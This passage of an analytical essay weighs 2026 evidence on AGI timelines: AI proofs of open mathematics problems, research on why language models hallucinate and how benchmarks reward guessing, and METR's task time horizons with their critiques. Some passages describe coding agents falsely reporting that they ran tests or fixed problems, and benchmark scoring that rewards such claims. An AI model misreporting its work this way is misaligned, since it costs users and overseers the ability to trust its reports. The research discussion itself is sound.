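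Models with near-perfect scores on already solved problems still fail on most open ones. On Epoch's FrontierMath Erdős set, which consists of open problems, GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of 68 and the other models solved none when each had a fixed budget. That is 3%, compared with roughly 9% in OpenAI's October release. The difference may mean little, because with so few problems, a true success rate anywhere from below 1% to about 10% could easily produce two successes, and OpenAI used a different model on problems it chose itself.

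### Laboratories and AI research

Volunteers checked 17 million lines of Lean in a day, but laboratory work is much slower, and even a correct idea from 2026 may not be solidly confirmed for years. So the lack of results in laboratory sciences is weaker evidence against AGI before 2030 than a lack of results in mathematics would be.

Claude's protein designs for Anthropic have laboratory support, but a standard test could measure their success, so the task resembles mathematics more than it resembles most of biology. Willison notes that Anthropic also used Claude to find cryptographic weaknesses, at a cost of $100,000, with prompts reminding it to look for hard findings instead of easy ones. Researchers can often confirm such a weakness by trying the attack, so cryptography also allows fairly quick checking.

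AI research matters more for the forecast, because AI that could do it well might speed up its own development. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents research questions from unpublished work, which made it hard to copy an answer. The agents did the engineering, but the original authors rejected the results in both case studies.

Two cases are a very small sample, and researchers may be harsh judges of other people's answers to their own questions. The agents also used models that predate the strongest mathematical results. Even so, the pattern fits the split between encapsulated and messy work in Newman's slow scenario.

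### How likely the record is under each hypothesis

This sign has appeared, by standards that people set in advance. Models have proved open conjectures that mathematicians cared about, and a single company has reported hundreds of results along with a success rate. The quasi-Riemann proof is almost exactly the kind of new connection that Wyeth had found missing. People had also named the Riemann hypothesis as a sign in advance. Scientific American's *The million-dollar math problem hardly anyone is trying to solve* recounts that Sutherland said in 2024 he would not want to meet an AI that could prove it. After the November proof, Yudkowsky called the hypothesis the "obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI".

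The case against treating these results as a sign of early AGI is that they depend on automatic checking, which lets developers train models without a person marking the answers and lets agents try hundreds of ideas and discard the failures with little effort. Neither is possible when the task is to choose a research direction or run a company, because good answers take months to recognise and experts disagree about them. *Understanding AI* suggests that models might solve the hardest mathematical problems and still struggle to plan a wedding.

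This objection explains much of the record, but perhaps not all of it. Lean can reject a wrong proof, but it can't identify which approach is worth another week of work. There are far too many possible proofs for blind search, so the models must have some ability to pick promising approaches. The main disagreement is whether that ability carries over to fields without an automatic checker, and Kirgis and colleagues' two cases are weak evidence that it doesn't yet.

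Some AI research can be checked quickly, since engineers can measure whether a change makes a model train faster. Nobody has shown that mathematical ability speeds up AI development, but it could for this reason, even if it never helps with tasks that lack quick checks, such as planning a wedding.

Wyeth's deeper doubt was whether AI can invent new concepts, and that also remains open. Terence Tao, the UCLA mathematician, said in March 2026 that a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between existing areas. The quasi-Riemann proof needed only connections between existing areas. If mathematicians extract an important new concept from Alpöge's 17 million lines and trace it to Claude, that would be much stronger evidence against Wyeth's view than the proof is.

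The results surprised most people, but surprise alone doesn't determine how much a result should change a forecast of early AGI. According to Understanding AI, superforecasters had given only a 10% chance that anyone would solve another Millennium problem by the end of 2026. Someone who puts the chance of early AGI at 20% could reach that 10% by giving a solution a 10% chance whether AGI comes early or late, and a solution would then leave their AGI forecast unchanged. They could also reach it by giving a solution a 30% chance if AGI comes early and a 5% chance if it comes late, and a solution would then raise their AGI forecast to 60%.

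A reasonable ratio for the whole record is probably about 2. The table uses rough guesses for how likely such a record was by the end of 2026, and applies them to two forecasters who both start at 20% but disagree about what happens after 2029.

| When AGI arrives | Chance of this record (assumed) | First forecaster, before and after | Second forecaster, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the end of 2029 | 15% | 20% → 36% | 20% → 29% |
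| 2030–34 | 12% | 20% → 29% | 50% → 57% |
| Later or never | 5% | 60% → 36% | 30% → 14% |

The first two chances are close because a world with AGI in 2032 would probably have produced much the same mathematics by now. The third is lower because progress would have to stall, or stay confined to checkable work, soon after an extraordinary year. The likelihood ratio is 2.2 for the first forecaster and 1.6 for the second, and both lose the most confidence in the distant dates. Someone who thinks mathematical ability develops almost separately from other abilities might raise the third chance to 10%, which would put the first forecaster at 26% instead of 36%.

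## False statements by language models

Most questions people ask language models can't be checked the way Lean checks a proof. Wyeth expected hallucinations to be easier to get rid of if AGI were near, and Newman's indicators included fewer silly mistakes. Error rates on some tests have dropped sharply since they wrote, partly because models now decline more of the questions they can't answer.

### Kinds of hallucination

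Some researchers count false statements as hallucinations, while others count unsupported statements, which may still be true. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) studies plausible falsehoods. *Innovation* (2026) uses a 2024 framework that doesn't distinguish true statements from false ones. In that framework, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it produces a statement that Wikipedia doesn't contain, even a correct new theorem.

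People use the word for at least four kinds of error:

- **Errors of recall.** Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a leading open model, for Adam Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong.
- **Claims that a supplied document doesn't support.** A summary of a contract might mention a clause that the contract lacks.
- **Invented citations.** The model refers to a paper or court case that doesn't exist.
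- **False reports by an agent of what it has done.** A coding agent might claim that it ran a program's tests when it never did.

These errors can have different causes. A model that gets an obscure birthday wrong may lack the information. A model summarising a contract has the text, and an agent usually has a record of its own actions, so missing information can't fully explain errors about either.

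### Why models guess

Kalai and colleagues argue that the initial training of a language model produces false statements even if every sentence in the training text is true. They compare writing true statements with the easier task of judging whether a given statement is valid. A model can learn to tell "Greetings" from "Greatings" because spelling follows patterns, but birthdays follow no pattern, so a model that has never seen a person's birthday can't tell the true date from the other 364. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares this to labelling pet photos by the pet's birthday, which would produce errors however advanced the algorithm was.

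To connect the two tasks, they turn the model into a judge. Let E be the number of plausible false statements. The judge accepts a statement if the model would generate it with a probability above 1/E. The judge's test is half true statements, drawn as often as they occur in the training text, and half false statements picked at random. Then, roughly:

rate of generated errors ≥ 2 × rate of misjudged statements

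The factor of 2 comes from the make-up of the test. Each false statement makes up 1/(2E) of the test, but the judge accepts it only if the model generates it more than 1/E of the time, which is at least twice its share of the test. If the judge rejects true statements, the model has given them too little probability, and most of the missing probability goes to false ones. This last step assumes that the model is calibrated, meaning roughly that its probabilities match how often things occur in the text. The exact theorem subtracts a term for poor calibration and another that is small when false statements far outnumber valid ones.

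For facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, a model's error rate should be at least about the share of training facts that appear exactly once. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a model trained only on that text should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The idea goes back to Turing, who estimated the chance of seeing something new from the share of observations that had occurred only once. If a birdwatcher has seen 100 birds, and 20 of them were the only one of their species she saw, the chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is about 20%.

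Rarity does not explain every hallucination. Language models are well known for inventing citations, even though web pages and reference lists mention published papers many times. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, a version of the work published in *Nature*, that neural networks may just be worse than databases at storing titles.

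Errors in counting letters also have little to do with rarity. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials. Models read text in chunks such as D/EEP/SEE/K, which makes letters hard to count. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the same company, avoided the error by spelling out the word and correctly counted one D.

#### Why further training doesn't stop it

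Further training could teach a model to say "I don't know", but most tests discourage this. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for that answer. The exception, WildBench, gave it partial credit, but possibly less than it gave a fair answer containing a hallucination. Developers use such scores to choose between versions of a model, so they tend to pick the versions that guess.

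Kalai and colleagues propose penalising wrong answers and stating the penalty in the question. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, where t is a threshold between 0 and 1. If a model's answer has probability p of being right, its expected score is:

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

The expected score from answering is positive only when p is greater than t. If t is 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points, so answering is worthwhile only when the model is more than 75% likely to be right. If there is no penalty, t is 0 and any chance of being right makes a guess worthwhile. Even a random guess at a birthday earns 1/365 of a point on average. The table shows the expected score from answering at different levels of confidence.

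| Chance of being right | No penalty (t = 0) | Penalty 1 (t = 0.5) | Penalty 3 (t = 0.75) | Penalty 9 (t = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.20 | −0.60 | −2.20 | −7.00 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

On SimpleQA, a 2024 set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered 24% correctly and 75% wrongly, and declined 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and declined 52%. The older model was slightly more accurate but gave almost three times as many wrong answers. If each correct answer earned 1 point and each wrong answer lost 1, o4-mini would score −51 per hundred questions and gpt-5-thinking-mini would score −4, which are both lower than the 0 a model would get by declining every question.

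The same incentive may encourage agents to make false reports. SWE-bench, one of the nine benchmarks, gives a coding agent credit only if its change to a program passes a set of tests. An agent that reports that it couldn't fix the problem scores zero, the same as one that falsely claims success.

### How far rates have fallen

Kalai and colleagues used SimpleQA to test a simple remedy on four leading models from 2025. Each model answered a question twice and then judged whether its two answers agreed. If they did, it gave the first answer; otherwise, it declined to answer. The percentages of wrong answers below are calculated from the published scores.

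| Model | Right | Wrong | Right with check | Wrong with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

The check removed about two-thirds of the wrong answers from three of the models and one-third from Claude. It also removed some right answers, so every model lost accuracy, and a developer who cared only about accuracy would have rejected the check.

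A newer test, AA-Omniscience, comes from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. The original version has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. A language model wrote the questions from academic and industry sources. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so declining to answer neither raises nor lowers it. The test also has a "hallucination rate", the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not correct. A model that gets 60% of questions right, 20% wrong and declines the other 20% has a hallucination rate of 50%, although only a fifth of its responses are wrong.

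In the November 2025 launch results for *AA-Omniscience*, Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that Claude 4.5 Haiku had the lowest hallucination rate, at 28%. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had rates more than three times as high. The best net score rose from 4.8 in the launch paper to 44 by September 2026. The table adds later results, including those that Artificial Analysis published in April 2026.

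| Date | Version | Best net score | Lowest hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | 1 | 4.8 (Claude 4.1 Opus) | 28% (Claude 4.5 Haiku) |
| April 2026 | 1 | 33 (Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview) | 17% (Grok 4.20) |
| September 2026 | 1 | 44 (GPT-6 Astra) | 1% (MiniCPM5-1B) |
| November 2026 | 1.1 | 54 (Gemini 4 Carbon) | 4% (Gemini 4 Argon) |

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* removed questions that had become too easy, and most models score lower on the new version, so the last row does not continue the trend.

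MiniCPM5-1B is a tiny model that can't know many of the answers. Its 1% hallucination rate means it almost always declined, or gave a partial answer, when it couldn't answer correctly. A low rate is therefore poor evidence of general ability. Leading models also differ greatly in how much they guess. On version 1.1, the published figures imply that Gemini 4 Carbon got about 59% of questions right and 5% wrong, while Claude Fable 5.1 got 68% right but 22% wrong. Which is more useful depends on how much harm a wrong answer would do.

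The most impressive drop in hallucination rate was between two OpenAI models, from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, with no loss of accuracy (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Astra therefore declined far more of the questions it would have got wrong while declining few it would have got right, which requires some ability to tell what it knows from what it would be guessing.

Developers' own figures need more caution. OpenAI's launch post for Astra first gave a hallucination rate of 4.2%, then changed it, according to Fortune (2026). A spokesperson said that OpenAI had corrected the figures to its best estimate and that most evaluations have noise of a few percentage points. Noise of that size is as large as the rate itself. Artificial Analysis's rate for the same model was 51%, so a chart that combined rates from different tests could show almost any trend.

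Answering short questions without access to sources is also unlike most professional work, where a lawyer or journalist has documents to consult. Artificial Analysis runs a test of 120 tasks based on real legal work in 24 areas of practice. The latest version checks every document the AI agent produces against the source documents, and gives no credit to work with a material hallucination, even if it meets every other requirement.

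### A deep limit or a scoring choice

Kalai and colleagues conclude that hallucinations are inevitable only for models that have had no training beyond the initial stage. To prove that a system can avoid them, they describe one that has a calculator and a database of questions and answers, and says "I don't know" to everything else. The example shows that a system can always decline to answer, but this one is nowhere near AGI, so it remains open whether a system can be both broadly useful and reliable.

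Kalai and colleagues cite proofs that, for broad classes of languages, any model that generalises beyond its training data will either produce invalid statements or fail to produce the full range of valid ones. The definitions in such theorems may differ from ordinary usage. By the definition in *Innovation*, for example, a model that could never hallucinate could never state anything absent from its source.

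An AI scientist would have to produce many ideas that turn out to be wrong. Claude's failed ideas about the zeros of the Riemann zeta function don't count as hallucinations, because Claude tested them before claiming anything. The harm comes from presenting a guess as a fact, so a model could in principle stop hallucinating while still producing many wrong ideas.

A test by Kalai and colleagues also weakens the scoring explanation. When they stated the penalties in the questions, models declined more often. But at penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four models scored below zero without the consistency check, so they would have done better by declining every question. Telling a model the right incentive does not remove its habit of guessing, perhaps because earlier training rewarded guessing, or because the model judges its own confidence poorly. Developers were also free to penalise wrong answers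 in their own training, whatever the public benchmarks rewarded. Three of the four researchers worked at OpenAI, which has an interest in calling the problem fixable, although anyone can check their calculation.

Evidence from 2026 fits the scoring explanation for false statements better than the idea that they reflect a deep limit. By September, Artificial Analysis was counting AA-Omniscience towards its main index of model intelligence, so guessing lowered a prominent score. Hallucination rates fell during the same year, though the timing doesn't prove that the scoring caused the fall.

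Developers may also have trained models to decline questions like those in AA-Omniscience, which wouldn't necessarily make the models more careful elsewhere. Artificial Analysis compared 86 models' scores on public and private questions and found an average difference of only 0.2 points. This makes it unlikely that many models had memorised the public questions, but a model trained to decline short factual questions in general would also score about the same on both sets.

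### Errors that AI can catch

In 2025, a commenter replied to Wyeth that careful prompting, a suitable model and a well-defined task could already bring hallucinations down to the low single digits. The commenter often asked a model to rewrite the prompt to reduce the risk of errors, answer the new prompt, then check its answer and fix any mistakes. The commenter estimated that this removed 50–90% of errors. Another method was to ask for sources, paste them into the next prompt and ask which claims they didn't support.

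These are one user's impressions, but the consistency check in the *Nature* experiment removed errors on a similar scale. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) also reports a reduction in a small test of older models, where an instruction to decline was enough to eliminate hallucinations by GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 50 questions. The test counted a hallucination whenever a model answered a question it should have declined, so it mainly measured whether models followed the instruction.

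The commenter and Wyeth may both be right, because Wyeth had in mind an easier fix for hallucinations than having users design prompts and paste in sources. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, said in 2023 that if language models disappointed economically, it would be because they were unreliable and people still had to double-check everything. Language models will not save people much work until this checking is built into the system.

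Once a system can catch and fix its own errors, its raw error rate matters less. A system that makes an error in 20% of its drafts but fixes 95% of those errors has a final error rate of 1%, which is lower than that of a system that makes an error in only 2% of its drafts but fixes none. People also misremember things, and competent professionals look up whatever they are unsure about. AGI therefore needs to recognise when it might be wrong and have some way to find out, but it doesn't need a perfect memory.

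How well a system can do this depends on the error. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* uses the word "confabulation" for answers that a model gives without enough knowledge and that change arbitrarily when someone repeats the question. The three wrong birthdays are an example, and asking twice would probably have exposed them. Asking twice works less well for counting the Ds in "DEEPSEEK". If the model says 2 half the time and 3 the other half, two answers will agree on a wrong number half the time. Asking twice would never expose a misconception that the model repeats every time.

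Outside checks can catch some of a language model's false statements. Lean can check proofs, a search can expose an invented citation, and someone reading an agent's log can see that it never ran the tests it reported. Many judgements about strategy or research direction can't be checked this way, so the model's estimate of its own uncertainty matters most there. Low rates of undetected error also matter more for agents, because errors accumulate over many steps.

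### How much the sign should move a forecast

By the end of 2026, hallucination rates had fallen sharply on factual tests, but some leading models still gave confident wrong answers to about a fifth of hard questions. How these results affect the odds of AGI before 2030 depends on why the errors persist and what AGI requires. The table gives rough guesses for three views, starting from a 20% forecast.

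| View of hallucinations | Chance of this record if early | Chance if late | Likelihood ratio | Forecast afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| They persist mainly because tests reward guessing | 80% | 75% | 1.07 | 21% |
| AGI needs to recognise its own errors, and models are learning to | 60% | 40% | 1.5 | 27% |
| Language models have a deep limit, and the remaining errors show it | 30% | 40% | 0.75 | 16% |

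If scoring is the main cause, rates of false statements fall when developers and their customers start to care about wrong answers, which could happen just as easily with AGI thirty years away. On the second view, the record is stronger evidence for AGI before 2030, because Astra seems to have become better at telling what it knows from what it doesn't. The likelihood ratio is still modest, since a world with AGI in 2032 would probably show the same improvement by now. On the third view, models should already be further past the limit if AGI is close, but the falls in 2026 were larger than a believer in such a limit would have expected, so the ratio is not far below 1.

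The scoring view has the best support. If the three views get weights of 50%, 30% and 20% under both hypotheses, the overall likelihood ratio is about 1.1, which raises a 20% forecast to 22%. A forecaster who in 2025 treated persistent hallucinations as strong evidence against early AGI should now discount much of that evidence, but has little reason to treat the improvement as strong evidence for early AGI.

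Further drops in false answers to short factual questions would add little evidence that AGI will arrive before 2030, because a developer can get them by rewarding "I don't know". The evidence would be much stronger if an agent worked for weeks on a messy project and reliably reported what it had failed to do, since nobody could train that habit with short questions alone.

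## Success on long tasks

An agent that works for weeks has many chances to make mistakes, so the length of the tasks it can finish measures more than its knowledge. Newman expected agents on a fast path to work for several hours at a time and then for months. Wyeth said he would change his mind about early AGI if METR's results held up. They have, and by late 2026 the tasks agents could finish had grown from about an hour of human work to about a week, though mainly for work that a program can grade.

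### How METR measures a time horizon

METR starts with a set of tasks of very different lengths. David Rein, a METR researcher, gives examples in AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*. In one of the shortest, the model picks which of a few files is likely to contain a password, which takes a person seconds. In a medium-length one, it writes a short script to process a table of data, which might take an experienced data scientist a few minutes. In one of the hardest, it repairs a neural network whose internal representations of words someone has scrambled. A machine-learning engineer needs about eight hours to do this reasonably well.

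METR pays skilled professionals to attempt the tasks and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which stops one very slow attempt from dominating. If nobody has tried a task or nobody has finished it, a researcher estimates the time. Each model then attempts each task several times, and each attempt either passes or fails. METR (2026) fits a logistic curve to the results, which amounts to:

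P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the human time for the task, and h and β are the two numbers that best fit the model's results. When t equals h, the chance of success is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. β measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β), which is a quarter of the 50% horizon when β is 1 and a sixteenth when β is 0.5.

By a long task, METR means one whose parts depend on each other, such as debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones. A thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems don't count as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could work on them at the same time.

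Rein wanted to explain why models could solve olympiad problems that very few people can solve, yet fail at errands only slightly harder than booking a flight. METR times people who already know the field, so its measure leaves out most of the difficulty of learning it and comes closer to counting the actions a task requires. His interviewer, Daniel Filan, objected that someone who knows how to solve a simple differential equation can do it about as fast as a long multiplication, though the equation seems harder. Rein thought the objection was fair and called the link between task length and agency an open question.

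### From an hour to a working week

| Model | METR's result published | 50% time horizon | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | March 2025 | about 60 minutes | Original set |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes | Original set |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | 4 hours 49 minutes | Original set |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026, corrected in March | 11 hours 59 minutes | Larger set |
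| Claude Mythos Preview | May 2026 | at least 16 hours | Larger set |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | about a working week | New set |

In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged the set from 170 tasks to 228 and more than doubled the number that take at least eight hours, from 14 to 31. In March it found that its curve-fitting software had mistakenly penalised steep curves, making every curve slightly too shallow. Removing the penalty lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%.

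By then, results for the best models depended heavily on the choice of curve. Claude Opus 4.6 occasionally failed tasks that take a person less than 15 minutes. When METR recalculated as if it had passed them all, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, because the logistic curve no longer had to fit those failures and could drop more steeply. Claude Mythos Preview then reached the limit of the task set, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable on those tasks.

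Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published METR's next measurements on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. The figure for GPT-6 Astra comes from Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), which takes it from a report in The Information and also gives a doubling time of roughly 3.6 months.

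These numbers are second-hand but consistent with the earlier ones. If a working week is 40 hours, the horizon grew fortyfold between the releases of Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 and GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, doubling about every three and a half months. It would have reached only about six hours if it had doubled every seven months, the rate METR reported in March 2025.

### How errors add up

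Suppose an agent has a 99% chance of getting each step of a task right, and any mistake ruins the result. It completes 10 steps 90% of the time, 69 steps half the time and 100 steps about 37% of the time. If it cuts its error rate from 1% to 0.1%, it can do about ten times as many steps with the same chance of success. Catching nine out of ten mistakes before they do damage has the same effect. The length of the tasks agents can complete can therefore grow very fast without any sudden new ability.

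The philosopher Toby Ord has proposed treating an agent's success rate like the decay of a radioactive atom. In his half-life model, the agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of human work that the task contains. If h is the 50% horizon, then:

P(success) = 0.5^(t/h)

An agent with a 50% horizon of one hour succeeds at half of one-hour tasks and a quarter of two-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon is about 19 minutes, or 0.32 of its 50% horizon, and its 99% horizon is about 52 seconds, or 1/69 of its 50% horizon.

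Real models have done worse than this at high reliability. METR put the 80% horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 27 minutes, 0.09 times its 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) puts the 80% horizon of GPT-5 at 25 minutes, 0.18 times its 50% horizon.

Tasks that a model can never do would widen the gap. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third and had mixed results on the rest. 80,000 Hours explains that METR uses these thirds as a rule of thumb for any model near its 50% horizon. Retrying helps only with the third that had mixed results. If the model has a 50% chance of success on each of those tasks and someone can recognise a correct result, five attempts raise overall success from 50% to about 66%, and more attempts cannot raise it above 67%.

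The half-life model can include tasks that a model always fails, whatever their length. If these make up 11% of tasks and the model follows Ord's curve on the rest, its 80% horizon is about 0.18 of its 50% horizon, like GPT-5's. If they make up 16%, the ratio is about 0.09, like that of Claude Opus 4.5. Neither model would then have a 99% horizon, because each would fail more than 1% of even the shortest tasks. But it would be odd for Claude Opus 4.5, the stronger model, to have more impossible tasks, so part of the gap probably comes from METR's curve. In the test that turned Claude Opus 4.6's failures on short tasks into successes, its 80% horizon almost doubled to over two hours and its 50% horizon fell to nine hours, which makes the ratio at least 0.22.

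METR says that measuring a 99% horizon requires about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of lengths, nearly all of them free of faults. If 2% of the tasks were broken, even a perfect model would score 98%, and its 99% horizon would come out as zero. The 99% horizon matters because some work is worth handing over to an AI only when success is almost certain.

### Wyeth's objections

In *Reactions to METR task length paper are insane*, Wyeth complained that the line had few points on it and suspected that it joined two different trends. He thought models without long written reasoning had stalled in 2023 at tasks of a few minutes, and that all the progress since then came from reasoning models, which use a kind of search. Search programs had mastered chess and Go long before, and adding these games to the graph would have flattened the line. He didn't think this was decisive, because reasoning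 models are far more general than game-playing programs. A commenter answered that progress had not stalled. METR had put GPT-4o at 9 minutes and two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 18 and 28 minutes, and none of these were reasoning models.

Other people expected the trend line to bend upwards as AI began to speed up AI research. Wyeth called this circular, because coding assistants let researchers try more small engineering improvements, which leads to AGI only if such improvements were going to lead there anyway. He also asked why the measured trend did not already include any help from AI. One commenter replied that such improvements had, in about five years, turned machines that couldn't talk into machines that write programs and give advice.

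Growth did speed up, from doubling every seven months to doubling about every four. That fits what his critics expected, but it doesn't show that AI caused the change. Developers had made coding agents a priority, and code is easy to check automatically. 80,000 Hours says the tasks in METR's set are probably the kind of work AI does best.

Wyeth's most durable objection was to the data points themselves. He accepted that models could do tasks in METR's set that take a person an hour, but he didn't believe they could do an hour's worth of thinking on most practical questions.

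### Errors in the level and errors in the slope

Some criticisms of METR's graph suggest that every horizon is too long, and others suggest that the doubling time is wrong. The second kind matters much more to a forecaster with a 2029 deadline. If every horizon were ten times too long, models would reach any given horizon 3.3 doublings later than the graph implies, which is about a year at the recent pace.

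#### Human times

Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the human times are far too long. METR recruited people mainly through its own employees' contacts, used roughly three successful attempts per task and paid by the hour, with bonuses for speed that most people couldn't expect to win. The recruits were also new to the work. Engineers who maintained a piece of METR's own code solved the same problems 5 to 18 times faster than they did. Even if the human times were 18 times too long on every task, correcting them would set the trend back only about 15 months at the recent pace.

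Witkin replies that the error may be larger for long tasks. If engineers who already know the work save most of their time on long tasks, a task that METR counts as eight hours might take them one hour, while a five-minute task still takes about five minutes. True horizons would then be growing more slowly than the graph shows. METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 long tasks in its enlarged set, so it could easily have missed such an error.

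*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated METR's results while allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The time horizons were sensitive to the method used, and accounting for people's failed attempts, for example, raised them by 28–47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The analysis could not test whether METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, which could bias the results.

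#### Few long tasks

In 2025, leading models had horizons of between one and four hours. *How to game the METR plot* counts only 14 tasks of that length in the original set, so one or two extra successes could noticeably lengthen a model's horizon. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed about 60% of tasks lasting one to two hours and none lasting two to four, perhaps because most of the longer ones were cybersecurity contests and developers were then wary of training models in cybersecurity. METR also published a description of each task, so a company could train on similar ones, even without meaning to.

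A single METR result means little because the margins of error are so wide. The 95% range for Claude Opus 4.5 ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* points out that the ranges for GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overlap substantially, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet was obviously better. One of the METR paper's researchers, replying to *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, explained that they had made about as few tasks as they could while keeping the errors acceptable. Those tasks were enough to measure a trend over six years, but they are a poor basis for comparing two models released a few months apart.

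The same critic suspected that METR's choice of curve produces the exponential trend almost automatically. A METR employee, speaking personally, tried a cruder curve and still found exponential growth. The employee attributed this to the tasks being spread fairly evenly over each doubling of length and models' raw scores rising at a fairly steady rate. Another commenter pointed out that OpenAI's o3, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 had raw scores of 66%, 70% and 75%, which METR's conversion turned into roughly a threefold rise in horizon. The commenter doubted that AI had become three times as capable that year. That is a good reason not to treat the horizon as a general scale of ability, but there is no better reason to treat the raw scores as one, and the longer tasks really are harder for models.

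#### Public solutions

Witkin identified 35 of the task families in the original set and found solutions on the internet for 11. A model that has seen a solution may be remembering it instead of working it out. METR later compared models' results with and without the roughly 15% of its tasks that were public. Most 50% horizons changed by 5–10%, in either direction. The exception was Claude Opus 4.6, whose horizon fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, almost entirely because of a handful of machine-learning tasks. Anthropic said it had not trained on those tasks. Even if it had, the drop would equal less than three months of progress at the recent pace.

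### Judgement and real research

The tasks are also much tidier than most work. They have clear goals and are scored automatically, and they involve no colleagues, few scarce resources and few irreversible mistakes. Witkin notes that in the original study no model passed more than 30% of the messier half of the tasks. METR agrees that its tasks are cleaner than real jobs, and found in later work that agents score substantially lower when people judge the whole product instead of running an automatic test.

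METR's November update tested models' judgement. In one task, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people, according to Newsroom America. Designing useful tests is close to what AI researchers do, so the first result is evidence about whether AI can take over AI research.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives figures for real work inside the company:

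| Human time for the research task | Agents' success, March 2026 | Agents' success, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. The company that made these estimates has an interest in the answer, though its agents look much less capable here than in METR's graph.

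A rough fit of METR's curve to these four numbers gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October, a doubling about every five months. The October figure is roughly a twentieth of the working week reported for GPT-6 Astra. The same fit gives an 80% horizon of 13 minutes in March and 16 minutes in October, so most of the improvement was in tasks that agents still often failed. The 80% figures are uncertain because they are far below the lengths OpenAI measured, but Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* also finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than popular forecasts implied.

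The difference matters for the 2030 deadline. The table shows when horizons, if they kept growing at a constant rate, would reach the time Wyeth had in mind for inventing an important idea, which ranges from a month to the length of a doctorate. The projections start from 40 hours on METR's tasks in September 2026 and 2.2 hours on OpenAI's in October.

| Length of task | METR's tasks, doubling every 3.6 months | METR's tasks, doubling every 7 months | OpenAI's research tasks, doubling every 5 months |
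|---|---|---|---|
| One month (167 hours) | April 2027 | November 2027 | May 2029 |
| One year (2,000 hours) | May 2028 | December 2029 | November 2030 |
| Four-year doctorate (8,000 hours) | December 2028 | February 2031 | September 2031 |

The reasoning that gave Wyeth dates after 2030 now gives dates mostly before 2030 when applied to METR's tasks, and dates both before and after 2030 when applied to OpenAI's real research. Extending either trend this far is risky. Projects that last months usually involve other people, and METR has no tasks in which an agent works with a person, so it isn't clear what a three-year horizon would mean. Growth might also speed up, since an AI system that could do everything people can would have no limit on task length. In one well-known forecasting model, changing a single assumption about how fast growth speeds up moves the arrival of fully automated coding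 from 2028 to 2050.

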